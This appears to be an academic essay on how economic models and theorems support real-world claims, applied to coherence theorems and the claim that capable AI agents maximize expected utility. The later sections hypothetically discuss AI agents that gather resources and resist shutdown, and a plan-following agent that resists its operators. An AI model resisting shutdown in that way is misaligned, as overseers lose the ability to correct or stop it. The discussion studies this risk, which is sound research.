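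Harmless details are not always easy to identify. Sugden's other main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which sellers know how good their own cars are and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, because the average car on sale is worth at most three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The cars would sell if sellers, like buyers, knew only the average quality.

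Sugden regards "half as much again" as a detail like Frank's age. But if cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners, every car could sell. The result also depends on the value of the worst car, as the table shows for cars worth up to $2,000.

| Value of the worst car to its owner | Best car that can sell | Share of cars that can sell |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | 0% |
| $200 | $600 | 22% |
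| $500 | $1,500 | 67% |
| $700 | $2,000 | 100% |

The market collapses completely only if the worst cars are worthless. A weaker result, that owners of the best cars can't sell them, holds in the second and third rows. In the last row, the sellers' extra knowledge doesn't change how many cars can sell. Sugden suggests that Akerlof had in mind a general principle, that trade falls in any market as information becomes more unequal. The market in the last row is an exception, although it is a version of Akerlof's own market and just as credible as the original.

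### Whether a model is a world or an argument

Sugden objected that robustness analysis "remains in the world of models". Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that Sugden relies on robustness without saying so. Taken literally, Schelling's checkerboard is an incredible world, since in real cities, for example, some people live above others. Readers accept the comparison with real cities because they believe that such differences don't affect the result. Schelling asserted this without proof, and later work partly confirmed it.

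Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think it is misleading to treat a model as a world that people explore. Most of us need pen and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers. The answer may surprise us, but nobody thinks we discovered it by observing the paper. In the same way, a modeller uses equations or a computer to draw conclusions from assumptions that are too complicated to work through unaided. An experimenter can learn something new about real materials, but the parts of a model have only the properties the modeller gave them, so anything we can learn about the world from the model was already in its assumptions.

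If so, there is no special problem about how models relate to reality. We only have to check the substantial assumptions against the world and test whether the conclusion still holds when we change the tractability assumptions. This view is more useful for theorems about agents because we can examine their assumptions one at a time, while it is hard to say whether an abstract space of agents and environments is a world that could have been real.

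In *Sugden on Economic Models*, Hoyningen-Huene (2018) objects to the form of Sugden's inference. Sugden reasons that real cities are segregated, that model cities with mild preferences become segregated, and that mild preferences are therefore probably at work in real cities. This is abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. Sugden counts abduction as a kind of induction, but Hoyningen-Huene says it yields only a risky hypothesis. A city could also be segregated because its laws kept one group out of certain districts, and a model of that city might be just as credible. To explain why an actual city is segregated, we have to rule out such alternatives, for example by showing that the city never had such laws.

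This objection seems right, and it applies to theorems too. If a system behaves as a theorem predicts, that is only weak evidence that it meets the theorem's assumptions when systems that don't meet them would behave the same way.

### Capacities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that Sugden's inference requires knowledge of capacities, which no model can supply. A capacity, in her sense, is a stable power to contribute to an effect, such as a massive body's power to attract other bodies. The earth pulls on a feather just as strongly in a gale as in a vacuum, although the feather moves differently. Because we know that gravity works like this, we can study it in a vacuum and apply what we learn outdoors.

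In *If No Capacities Then No Credible Worlds* (2009), Cartwright accepts that the checkerboard describes a credible world, though one with almost no chance of existing. But to apply a result from the model to a city, we have to assume that the cause contributes the same thing in both places. A model can measure the contribution if there is one, but evidence that the contribution is stable has to come from elsewhere.

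Some causes may make no stable contribution. Cartwright's example comes from John Stuart Mill's writing on the position of women. Mill's opponents said that women lacked curiosity and independence of thought. Mill replied that even if women did not show these qualities, this was how their natural capacities developed in a society that discouraged them. The effect depends on the social setting as well as the capacity, so we can't discover what the capacity does by imagining it without a setting.

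Cartwright and Sugden also disagree about how robust Schelling's result is. In 2007, Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend modelled people who always prefer more integration to less and don't mind whether they are in the majority or the minority. Whether these people end up segregated depends on the layout of the space they live in. Cartwright takes this as evidence against the robustness of the result. In *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms* (2009), Sugden replies that these preferences are wholly different from the ones Schelling assumed. With Schelling's preferences, segregation appears in many layouts.

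Sugden's reply defends the claim that the preferences in Schelling's model lead to segregation, but it doesn't settle whether the residents of a particular city have those preferences.

### Models that show something is possible

A model may not need to describe a real mechanism to be useful. *Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines*, a reply to Cartwright, argues that many economic models are not meant to isolate capacities, and that a good model can instead improve our knowledge of possible worlds. Schelling wrote that simple demonstrations can discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that...". His checkerboard model is a counterexample to one such claim, that sharp segregation requires either a deliberate policy or strong prejudice.

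The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed this idea in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009). A minimal model need not resemble any real system or obey known laws. Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can still learn from it if it gives us good reason to change our confidence in a claim about the world, and that it can do this when the claim is that something is impossible or necessary. We can therefore use the checkerboard to challenge the claim that segregation requires prejudice without showing that any actual city works like it. The model still has to be credible enough to count as a relevant possibility. A model in which people could read each other's minds would not count against the claim if the claim was about people like us.

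In 2000, Sugden argued that Schelling was offering more than a counterexample, since a counterexample alone would not have needed Schelling's long discussion of real behaviour. By 2009, Sugden regretted having called Schelling's and Akerlof's strategies clearly realist, but he still thought that credible worlds could support inferences about the real world.

Showing that an outcome is possible does not show how often it occurs. In the hawk–dove game, a biological model of fights over resources such as territory, animals can settle disputes by a rule that the owner fights and the intruder retreats. If an injury harms an animal more than the territory would benefit it, this rule is stable, because an animal that breaks it while others follow it does worse. The opposite rule, under which owners give way to any intruder, is stable for the same reason. Sugden notes that the biologist John Maynard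 Smith later learned of a few apparent cases of such paradoxical rules in nature, and saw their rarity as supporting the view that they are possible but unlikely.

### Cartwright on the structure behind a deduction

In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2007) defends unrealistic assumptions that leave out other causes, comparing them to the very smooth slope in Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. But economic models also contain false assumptions that don't remove any disturbing cause. These are included because no conclusion would follow without them, and they can be very misleading.

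In *The Limits of Exact Science* (1999), Cartwright illustrates this with a 1992 model by Christopher Pissarides. The model is about whether unemployment lasts longer because people lose their skills while out of work, which discourages employers from creating jobs. Cartwright lists sixteen assumptions, among them that there are two generations of equal size, that each is in the job market for exactly two periods, and that every job lasts one period. A worker's chance of meeting an employer depends only on the numbers of jobs and workers. Workers and firms set pay through a particular kind of bargain, which in the simplest case splits the worker's output evenly between them.

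Suppose a skilled worker produces 2 units and an older worker who was unemployed in the last period produces 1.5. If 90 per cent of the older generation had jobs in the last period, the average job-seeker, young or old, will produce 1.975. If only 50 per cent had jobs, the average falls to 1.875. Firms get half of this output, so after a bad period they expect less profit from each hire and open fewer jobs. More people are then unemployed and lose their skills, so firms open fewer jobs in the next period too. If nobody loses skills, the average is always 2 and the last period's unemployment has no effect.

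Suppose instead that pay is set so that workers who have lost skills bear the whole cost themselves, accepting 0.5 where skilled workers get 1. The firm then makes 1 from every hire, whatever the worker's history, so a bad period no longer discourages it from opening jobs. Skill loss is just as severe as before, but it no longer prolongs unemployment.

Cartwright attributes the difference from physics to the concepts each field uses. If we ignore every influence on a planet except the sun, the laws of motion and gravity are enough to derive its elliptical orbit. Economics has few principles of that strength. Its concepts, such as jobs and skills, apply directly to everyday life, but little follows from them alone. Economists who want a rigorous proof therefore have to describe a very particular economy in which they can derive the result. The proof is valid for that economy, but it depends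 on those particular details, which is a reason to doubt that the result holds in others.

People who prove theorems about agents face the same difficulty. Because few accepted laws describe how agents in general behave, much of what these theorems conclude has to come from added structure, such as the bets specified in coherence theorems.

A model's general lesson can also be unclear. In *Models: Parables v Fables*, Cartwright (2010) thinks models are more like parables than fables, since a fable usually comes with its moral, while most well-known parables need an interpretation from outside. We could take Pissarides's model to show that loss of skill prolongs unemployment. But the change to the pay assumption suggests that unemployment persists when it makes the average job-seeker less profitable to hire. Loss of skill would then be only one possible cause, and only where firms bear part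 of the cost.

### Chameleon models

A model with doubtful assumptions does no harm if everyone remembers that they are doubtful, but people can forget. In *Chameleons*, the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a "chameleon" when people apply its conclusions to the real world without enough criticism, even though its assumptions have only a dubious connection to that world.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. An economist, Q, publishes a model in which certain assumptions imply X. Q may only have wanted to explore the assumptions. Others then write that "Q shows that X", and some readers begin to treat X as a plausible statement about the economy. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, the model's supporters answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions. Or they say that the truth of X is an empirical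 matter and that we must take X seriously until tests have rejected it, which makes X, in Pfleiderer's phrase, "innocent until proven guilty".

Admati and Hellwig (2022) give an example from banking. The Squam Lake Report, a set of financial reform proposals by a group of economists, says that debt, especially short-term debt, disciplines bank managers. Admati and Hellwig point out that the report presents this as a fact about real banks, although it comes mainly from theoretical models. In those models, depositors and other short-term lenders watch the managers and threaten to withdraw their money. The models assume this behavior, so they can't show whether real depositors watch their banks this way.

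Short descriptions of theorems about agents can lead readers to the same mistake. "An agent that cannot be exploited maximizes expected utility" leaves out the theorem's assumptions about bets and resources, just as "Q shows that X" leaves out the assumptions behind X.

### Friedman's defence and Musgrave's reply

The reply that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions goes back to Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman argued that the test of a theory is how well it predicts what it is meant to predict. For example, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as possible, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves don't deliberate, but the prediction is good. Friedman added that important theories often have wildly inaccurate assumptions, because they explain a lot while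 leaving out most of the detail.

Alan Musgrave's reply, *"Unreal Assumptions" in Economic Theory* (1981), distinguishes three things that people may mean by an assumption that looks false. They may mean that some factor is present but makes no noticeable difference (a negligibility assumption), that the theory applies only where the factor is absent (a domain assumption), or that they are simplifying temporarily and intend to remove the simplification later (a heuristic assumption).

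Negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions need different defences. Someone who ignores air resistance when dropping a cannonball from a tower is assuming that its effect is negligible, which is true for a cannonball but not for a feather. The theory predicts well when that assumption is true, so its success is no reason to ignore whether assumptions are true. A domain assumption limits where a theory applies, so a theory is weaker if its domain assumption is seldom true. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification, and somebody still has to work out what happens without it.

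The assumption that an agent is optimal could be any of the three kinds. If a theorist makes it as a domain assumption and a reader applies the result to a system that is good but not optimal, the reader has turned it into a negligibility assumption, which is the kind of switch that Pfleiderer's chameleon models depend on.

Friedman's standard also requires predictions that somebody has checked. Sugden notes that neither Schelling nor Akerlof made an explicit, testable prediction. Theorems about AI systems that nobody has built have no record of predictions, so we have to judge them mostly by their assumptions. How carefully we need to check those assumptions depends partly on how we use the result. The blogger mathbabe comments in *Chameleon models* (2014), a post about Pfleiderer's paper, that assumptions matter more when the stakes are larger.

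### Five questions to ask of a theorem

The following questions combine Sugden's and Cartwright's concerns with the methods of robustness analysis and de-idealization. They apply to any theorem used to support a claim about a real system. Akerlof's used-car market shows how to answer them.

1. **Could we establish the premises without the conclusion?** If not, the theorem restates its premises. Akerlof's model passes. We could find out what sellers know and what cars are worth to buyers without knowing how many cars are sold.

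2. **Which assumption is decisive?** An assumption is decisive if replacing it with an equally plausible one removes or reverses the conclusion. There may be several. In Akerlof's model, unequal information is decisive, as it should be, because it is the mechanism that Akerlof wanted to study. But the collapse of the market also depends on the worst cars being worthless, which looks like a minor detail. A theorem is in trouble when a decisive assumption is there only for convenience.

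3. **Has anyone varied that assumption?** Varying other assumptions is no substitute. Testing Akerlof's model with five colours of car would tell us nothing about what happens when the worst car is worth $700.

4. **Does the result degrade gradually as the assumptions are relaxed?** The pendulum formula does, but the prediction about Duhem's particle does not. Akerlof's result is like the pendulum formula. If the worst car is worth $10 instead of nothing, about 1 per cent of the cars can sell.

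5. **Can we check the premises on an actual system?** Someone studying used cars could have mechanics inspect them and ask buyers what they would pay. For a trained AI system, we can measure its score on a task, but it is much harder to find out whether it has consistent preferences over every possible outcome. If nobody can check a decisive premise, the claim about the system remains a conjecture.

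## Coherence theorems and the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility

Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on the claim that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximized expected utility. People who make this claim usually add that such an agent would pursue its goals consistently, gather resources and resist being switched off. They support the claim about expected utility with coherence theorems and the harmless-sounding premise that capable agents don't throw away things they want.

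### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem about expected utility is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a known probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in a post discussed below (Thornley (2023), *There are no coherence theorems*), lists its four axioms:

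- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it gets Z otherwise in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

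An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, multiplied each number by the outcome's probability, and chose the lottery with the highest total. If an agent violates any axiom, no such numbers exist.

Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can give the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent likes some chance of winning the car just as much as a bicycle for certain. If that chance is 30 per cent, the bicycle's utility is 0.3. Now we offer the agent either a 50 per cent chance of a bicycle or a 20 per cent chance of a car. We can replace the bicycle with the 30 per cent chance of a car that the agent likes equally, so the first lottery is as good as a 15 per cent chance of a car. The agent must therefore choose the second. Multiplying utilities by probabilities gives the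 same answer, because 0.5 × 0.3 is less than 0.2 × 1.

The axioms rule out choices that many people make. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the sure million the first time and the chance of $5 million the second time. This pattern violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options.

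### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent that breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The axioms themselves contain nothing about losing money, so the connection depends on these arguments.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and $1, and will pay a cent for any swap to a slice they prefer. They pay a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. They now have 97 cents and the slice they started with, and after 33 rounds they have one cent left.

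This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the person knows there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the trading, they can reason backwards. At the last offer, they would swap onion for mushroom. So accepting the second offer means ending up with mushroom, and they prefer the pineapple they would already have. They therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, and have paid one cent for a slice they like better.

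A different sequence of offers makes this person pay unnecessarily too. The seller first offers an onion slice for one cent. If the person refuses, the seller offers a free pineapple slice, and if they refuse again, a free choice between onion and mushroom. At the last step, the person would choose mushroom. At the second step, they would therefore take pineapple, which they prefer to mushroom. So at the first step, they are choosing between onion for a cent and free pineapple, and they pay for the onion. They could have had the same onion slice for free by refusing the first two offers and choosing onion at the last step.

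Yudkowsky calls a choice like this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. Avoiding dominated strategies can force an agent to act as though it had a consistent scale of value, even if it would reject the idea of one. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million, and a dialysis machine would save three lives for $100,000. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could switch and save two more lives for $900,000 less. If no such improvement is possible, we can find a price per life that fits all his decisions, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. Robert may never have thought of a price, and several prices may fit equally well.

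Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are and we can't see it defeating its own purposes, it will look coherent to us, and we may as well describe it as maximizing expected utility. This conclusion requires a theorem connecting the avoidance of dominated strategies with expected utility, and knowledge of what kinds of things the machine's utility can depend on.

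### What utility may depend on

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the objection using a creature that twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the creature does what it actually does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximizes this function perfectly. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped if they wanted a weekend in Paris. If utility can depend on whole histories, we can't infer from the fact that an AI system maximizes expected utility whether it will gather resources or do nothing.

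The claim that capable agents maximize expected utility has content only if we limit what utility may depend on. For example, Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, consider a world without chance, in which an agent's action depends only on the current state and the time, and only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies are optimal only when all final states are equally valuable.

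The two-room machine shows how the proof works. The machine makes three moves, and all that matters is which room it ends in.

| Policy | Final room, starting in Left | Final room, starting in Right | When the policy is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in Left, stay in Right | Right | Right | Right is worth at least as much as Left |
| Stay in Left, switch in Right | Left | Left | Left is worth at least as much as Right |
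| Always stay | Left | Right | only if the rooms are worth the same |
| Always switch | Right | Left | only if the rooms are worth the same |

A machine that always stays in the room where it starts could have moved to the other room instead. Staying in Left is optimal only if Left is worth at least as much as Right, and staying in Right is optimal only if Right is worth at least as much as Left. Always staying is therefore optimal only if the two rooms are worth the same. Wentworth and Lorell extend this reasoning to longer chains of choices and larger worlds.

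If we also let the machine value its own moves, the result no longer holds. For example, "always switch" is optimal for a machine that gets a point for every switch. Wentworth and Lorell say that their theorem depends on ruling this out. They treat coherence as a constraint on agents that act now to influence something distant, and accept that an agent with mostly short-range aims need not satisfy it.

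Even with the restriction, the theorem limits only the machine's last move in the two-room world. The machine could wander between the rooms for a million moves and still be optimal, because it can reach either room from wherever it is. Earlier moves matter only when they change what the machine can reach later.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, points out that classical coherence theorems give an agent utilities only over outcomes it can bet on, while economists and AI researchers routinely use utility functions over entire states of the world, which no agent can bet on. Wentworth wants to be able to say in what sense a bacterium approximately maximizes expected utility and a rock does not, but if any utility function is allowed, the rock also counts as maximizing expected utility.

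A restriction to outcomes may well be reasonable for many AI systems. If developers reward a system only for finished results, training will tend to remove habits that waste effort without improving those results. But the theorem assumes the restriction, so someone has to show that training produced it in the system in question.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but doesn't think this makes coherence irrelevant. Shah's objection is about what is logically possible, but people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. An agent's internal preferences may also conflict, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

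Grace's example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. The program might conceivably have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have gym access and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change, and so do its makers' preferences. Competition with more coherent agents might also push it to change.

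Grace guesses that such changes would usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that inconsistently values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some elaborate sequence of trades. It would then waste less and so have a greater effect on the world.

Grace is cautious about how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. And if a system has nothing like preferences, it is unclear whether coherence arguments apply to it at all. On this view, the theorems describe how agents have an incentive to change, and only evidence about real agents can show how much they do. Whether those changes lead to expected utility maximization depends on whether every departure from it makes the agent worse off.

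### Incomplete preferences

In a 2023 post, Thornley uses "coherence theorems" to mean theorems showing that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examines the results people usually cite and argues that none of them shows this.

| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when we can represent it as maximizing expected utility | Any connection with dominated strategies |
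| Savage's theorem | A similar result, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book argument | A bettor can guarantee a profit against an agent exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
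| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two identical pots of ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to either pot makes that pot better. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent doesn't satisfy it automatically just because it has to do something when offered a choice.

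Let A be the egg with $10, A− the egg with $9, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A−. Since it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−, it may make both swaps and end up with the same egg and a dollar less.

But its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it refuses A− after giving up A, and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to the album.

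Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to go against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A to choose later between X and Y. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. If X is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to choose Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X, but then Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would never have turned down A.

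The rule requires an agent to remember its past choices. An agent that gave up A for the album will refuse to trade the album for A−, while an agent that has always owned the album may accept, even though both have the same possessions and get the same offer. Wentworth found the same dependence on history in financial markets.

An agent that behaves in both of these ways is incoherent by the standard of Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem. It sometimes chooses B over A− and sometimes A− over B, which can be optimal only if the two have equal value. It also gave up A for B, so B must be worth at least as much as A. And A must be worth at least as much as A−, because the agent takes the extra dollar whenever it chooses directly between them. All three must therefore have the same value. Yet the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, so in this case it loses nothing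 by failing to maximize any interesting utility function over final outcomes.

Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence is about revealed preferences, the preferences we can infer from an agent's choices, and that it applies even to agents whose other preferences have gaps. That is true of their theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent with such gaps has any reason to change.

Some readers of Thornley's post objected to its definition of "coherence theorem". Yudkowsky uses the term for any result showing that agents which avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour have some kind of consistency. The entry on coherence theorems in Arbital, an online collection of explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, also includes results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. On that definition, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem counts. Thornley answered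 that widening the definition doesn't help, because the theorems it adds can't support the argument. This seems right, since the step from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility still needs a reason to expect completeness, whatever we call the theorems.

Thornley adds that the arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues for all four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), by the philosopher Adam Bales, also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails, but holds that we can learn how to model advanced AI systems from the way it fails.

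### Whether gaps tend to close

Wentworth once thought that gaps in an agent's preferences did not leave it worse off, but later changed position. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with such gaps can often do better by committing in advance to fill them.

In the example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows.

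| Person | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni.

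They can fix this with a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises, with some probability, not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they are as likely as before to end up with anchovy. Suppose that they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Then John should always make the promise, and David should make it with probability 7/9. The chances of ending up with each topping are:

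| Topping | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The only change is that 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer. After David's random draw, the pair's preferences are either complete or still have a gap that another contract might close. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has an incentive to remove them, and that only expected-utility maximizers lack this incentive.

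They describe the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. This makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand, but less sense if the agent sets them itself. The argument also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no contract that both would sign.

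The philosophical dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will not resist being shut down. That proposal may fail if capable agents tend to lose these gaps.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers with a formal version of Thornley's rule. At each point, the agent may follow any plan that its preferences permit, unless that plan was strictly worse than another available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that plans by backward induction and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. John and David do badly because they refuse every swap between options they can't compare. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could instead plan to accept anchovy on the way from mushroom to pepperoni.

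Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, and argues that it wouldn't if it faced only options it already knew about. New options can have this effect, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the agent gives up the egg with $10 for the album, and is then unexpectedly offered the egg with $9. The rule forbids it to accept, so it acts as if it preferred the album. But if the offer is the egg with $11, the agent may either accept or keep the album. The rule always lets it choose between the best egg and the best album it has encountered.

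One reader objected that Petersen had solved the problem only by definition. The agent picks a plan at the start, perhaps arbitrarily, and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. If it happens to pick a plan that prevents shutdown rather than one that leads to it, it will resist its operators as firmly as any expected-utility maximizer. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans the agent found acceptable at the start, since this shows where it has no preference.

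Both sides have a point because they address different questions. Petersen's proofs show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, so the simple coherence argument fails. The objection shows that such an agent may still be unsafe. The proofs also don't show that training would produce an agent that follows Petersen's rule. Training might favour complete preferences, because an agent that has them doesn't need to remember what it has turned down.

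### Tests on language models

We can also test whether actual AI systems satisfy the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes doing this systematically, using theorems that apply to a finite set of answers, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers every possible lottery and nobody can test them all.

The simplest test is about probabilities. Suppose a model gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. A bettor can charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. The model pays $1.30 and gets $1 back whichever way the coin lands. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar of stakes, which here is 15 cents. If that profit is zero, some consistent set of probabilities fits all the model's answers.

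To test preferences, Andrews uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The tester repeatedly gives the model a budget and a set of prices and asks what it would buy. Suppose the budget is always $10. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, the model buys 2 apples and 4 bananas. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 bananas. Each time, it spent all $10 on one basket when it could have bought the other for $8 and kept $2. No utility function that rises when the model gets more of both fruits fits both choices.

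The critical cost efficiency index is a standard score for such choices. The tester shrinks the budgets used in these comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens at 80 per cent of their original size, so the score is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent model.

Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave budget problems of this kind to GPT-3.5, a model now long superseded. Its average score was above 0.997 on problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, which is higher than people score in comparable experiments. But the test used few budgets and only two goods per problem, so it could easily have missed inconsistencies. A program can also score highly without having anything we would call a goal. One that always spends half its money on each good scores exactly 1, because this rule maximizes the product of the two quantities. In 2025,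 Wen also found that telling models to answer as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made their choices substantially less consistent.

Other studies that Andrews describes tested the expected-utility axioms themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms, though some of these models had undesirable goals. In 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but far fewer when models reasoned more before answering. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that newer models departed less from rational choice than older ones. These results fit Grace's idea of a pressure towards coherence, but they don't show what makes the models more coherent. Developers train models on human text and reward them for correct answers, and either practice could make the models' choices more consistent even if nothing penalized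 them for being exploitable.

Most of these studies directly test the conclusion of the coherence argument. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. If a model's choices satisfy the axioms, we have measured what the argument was supposed to predict, and we don't need a premise about exploitation. Chadwick and colleagues tested that premise in 2025 and showed that they could use Dutch books and money pumps to exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences. The models they studied did not avoid sure losses, so the argument did not apply to them, though it might apply to more capable ones.

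Tests of this kind can also miss the gaps that Thornley describes. If a model must choose between the egg and the album, it will choose one, and a tester who treats every choice as a preference has assumed completeness. To find a gap, the tester has to make one option slightly better and see whether the choice changes. This is harder with language models because their answers vary between attempts. If a model chooses the egg half the time, and still does so when the egg comes with an extra dollar, it may have a gap, or it may just be insensitive to small sums.

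These are also mostly answers to hypothetical questions. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still not act on that ranking during a long task with real tools.

### Five questions about the coherence argument

We can establish the premises by watching an agent trade and seeing whether it accepts sure losses, before we know whether any utility function fits its choices. The theorem that an agent satisfying the four axioms maximizes expected utility is also informative, since it isn't obvious that four such conditions allow a single scale of value. But if utility can depend on whole histories, the conclusion is true of everything, including rocks, without any premises.

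The conclusion rests on two assumptions, neither of which is obviously true of a trained AI system. The first is completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the same losses, without maximizing expected utility over its possessions, if it remembers the options it has rejected and refuses anything worse. The second assumption is the limit on what utility may depend on.

Thornley dropped the completeness assumption and argued that agents could still avoid dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell then allowed agents to make commitments in advance, and found that they would face pressure towards complete preferences. Petersen replied by changing how the agent chooses, and proved that it could avoid dominated strategies even with incomplete preferences. This exchange has been useful because each side changed the assumption that the other relied on. Nobody has yet made the same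 comparison for agents whose rules come from training rather than their own choice.

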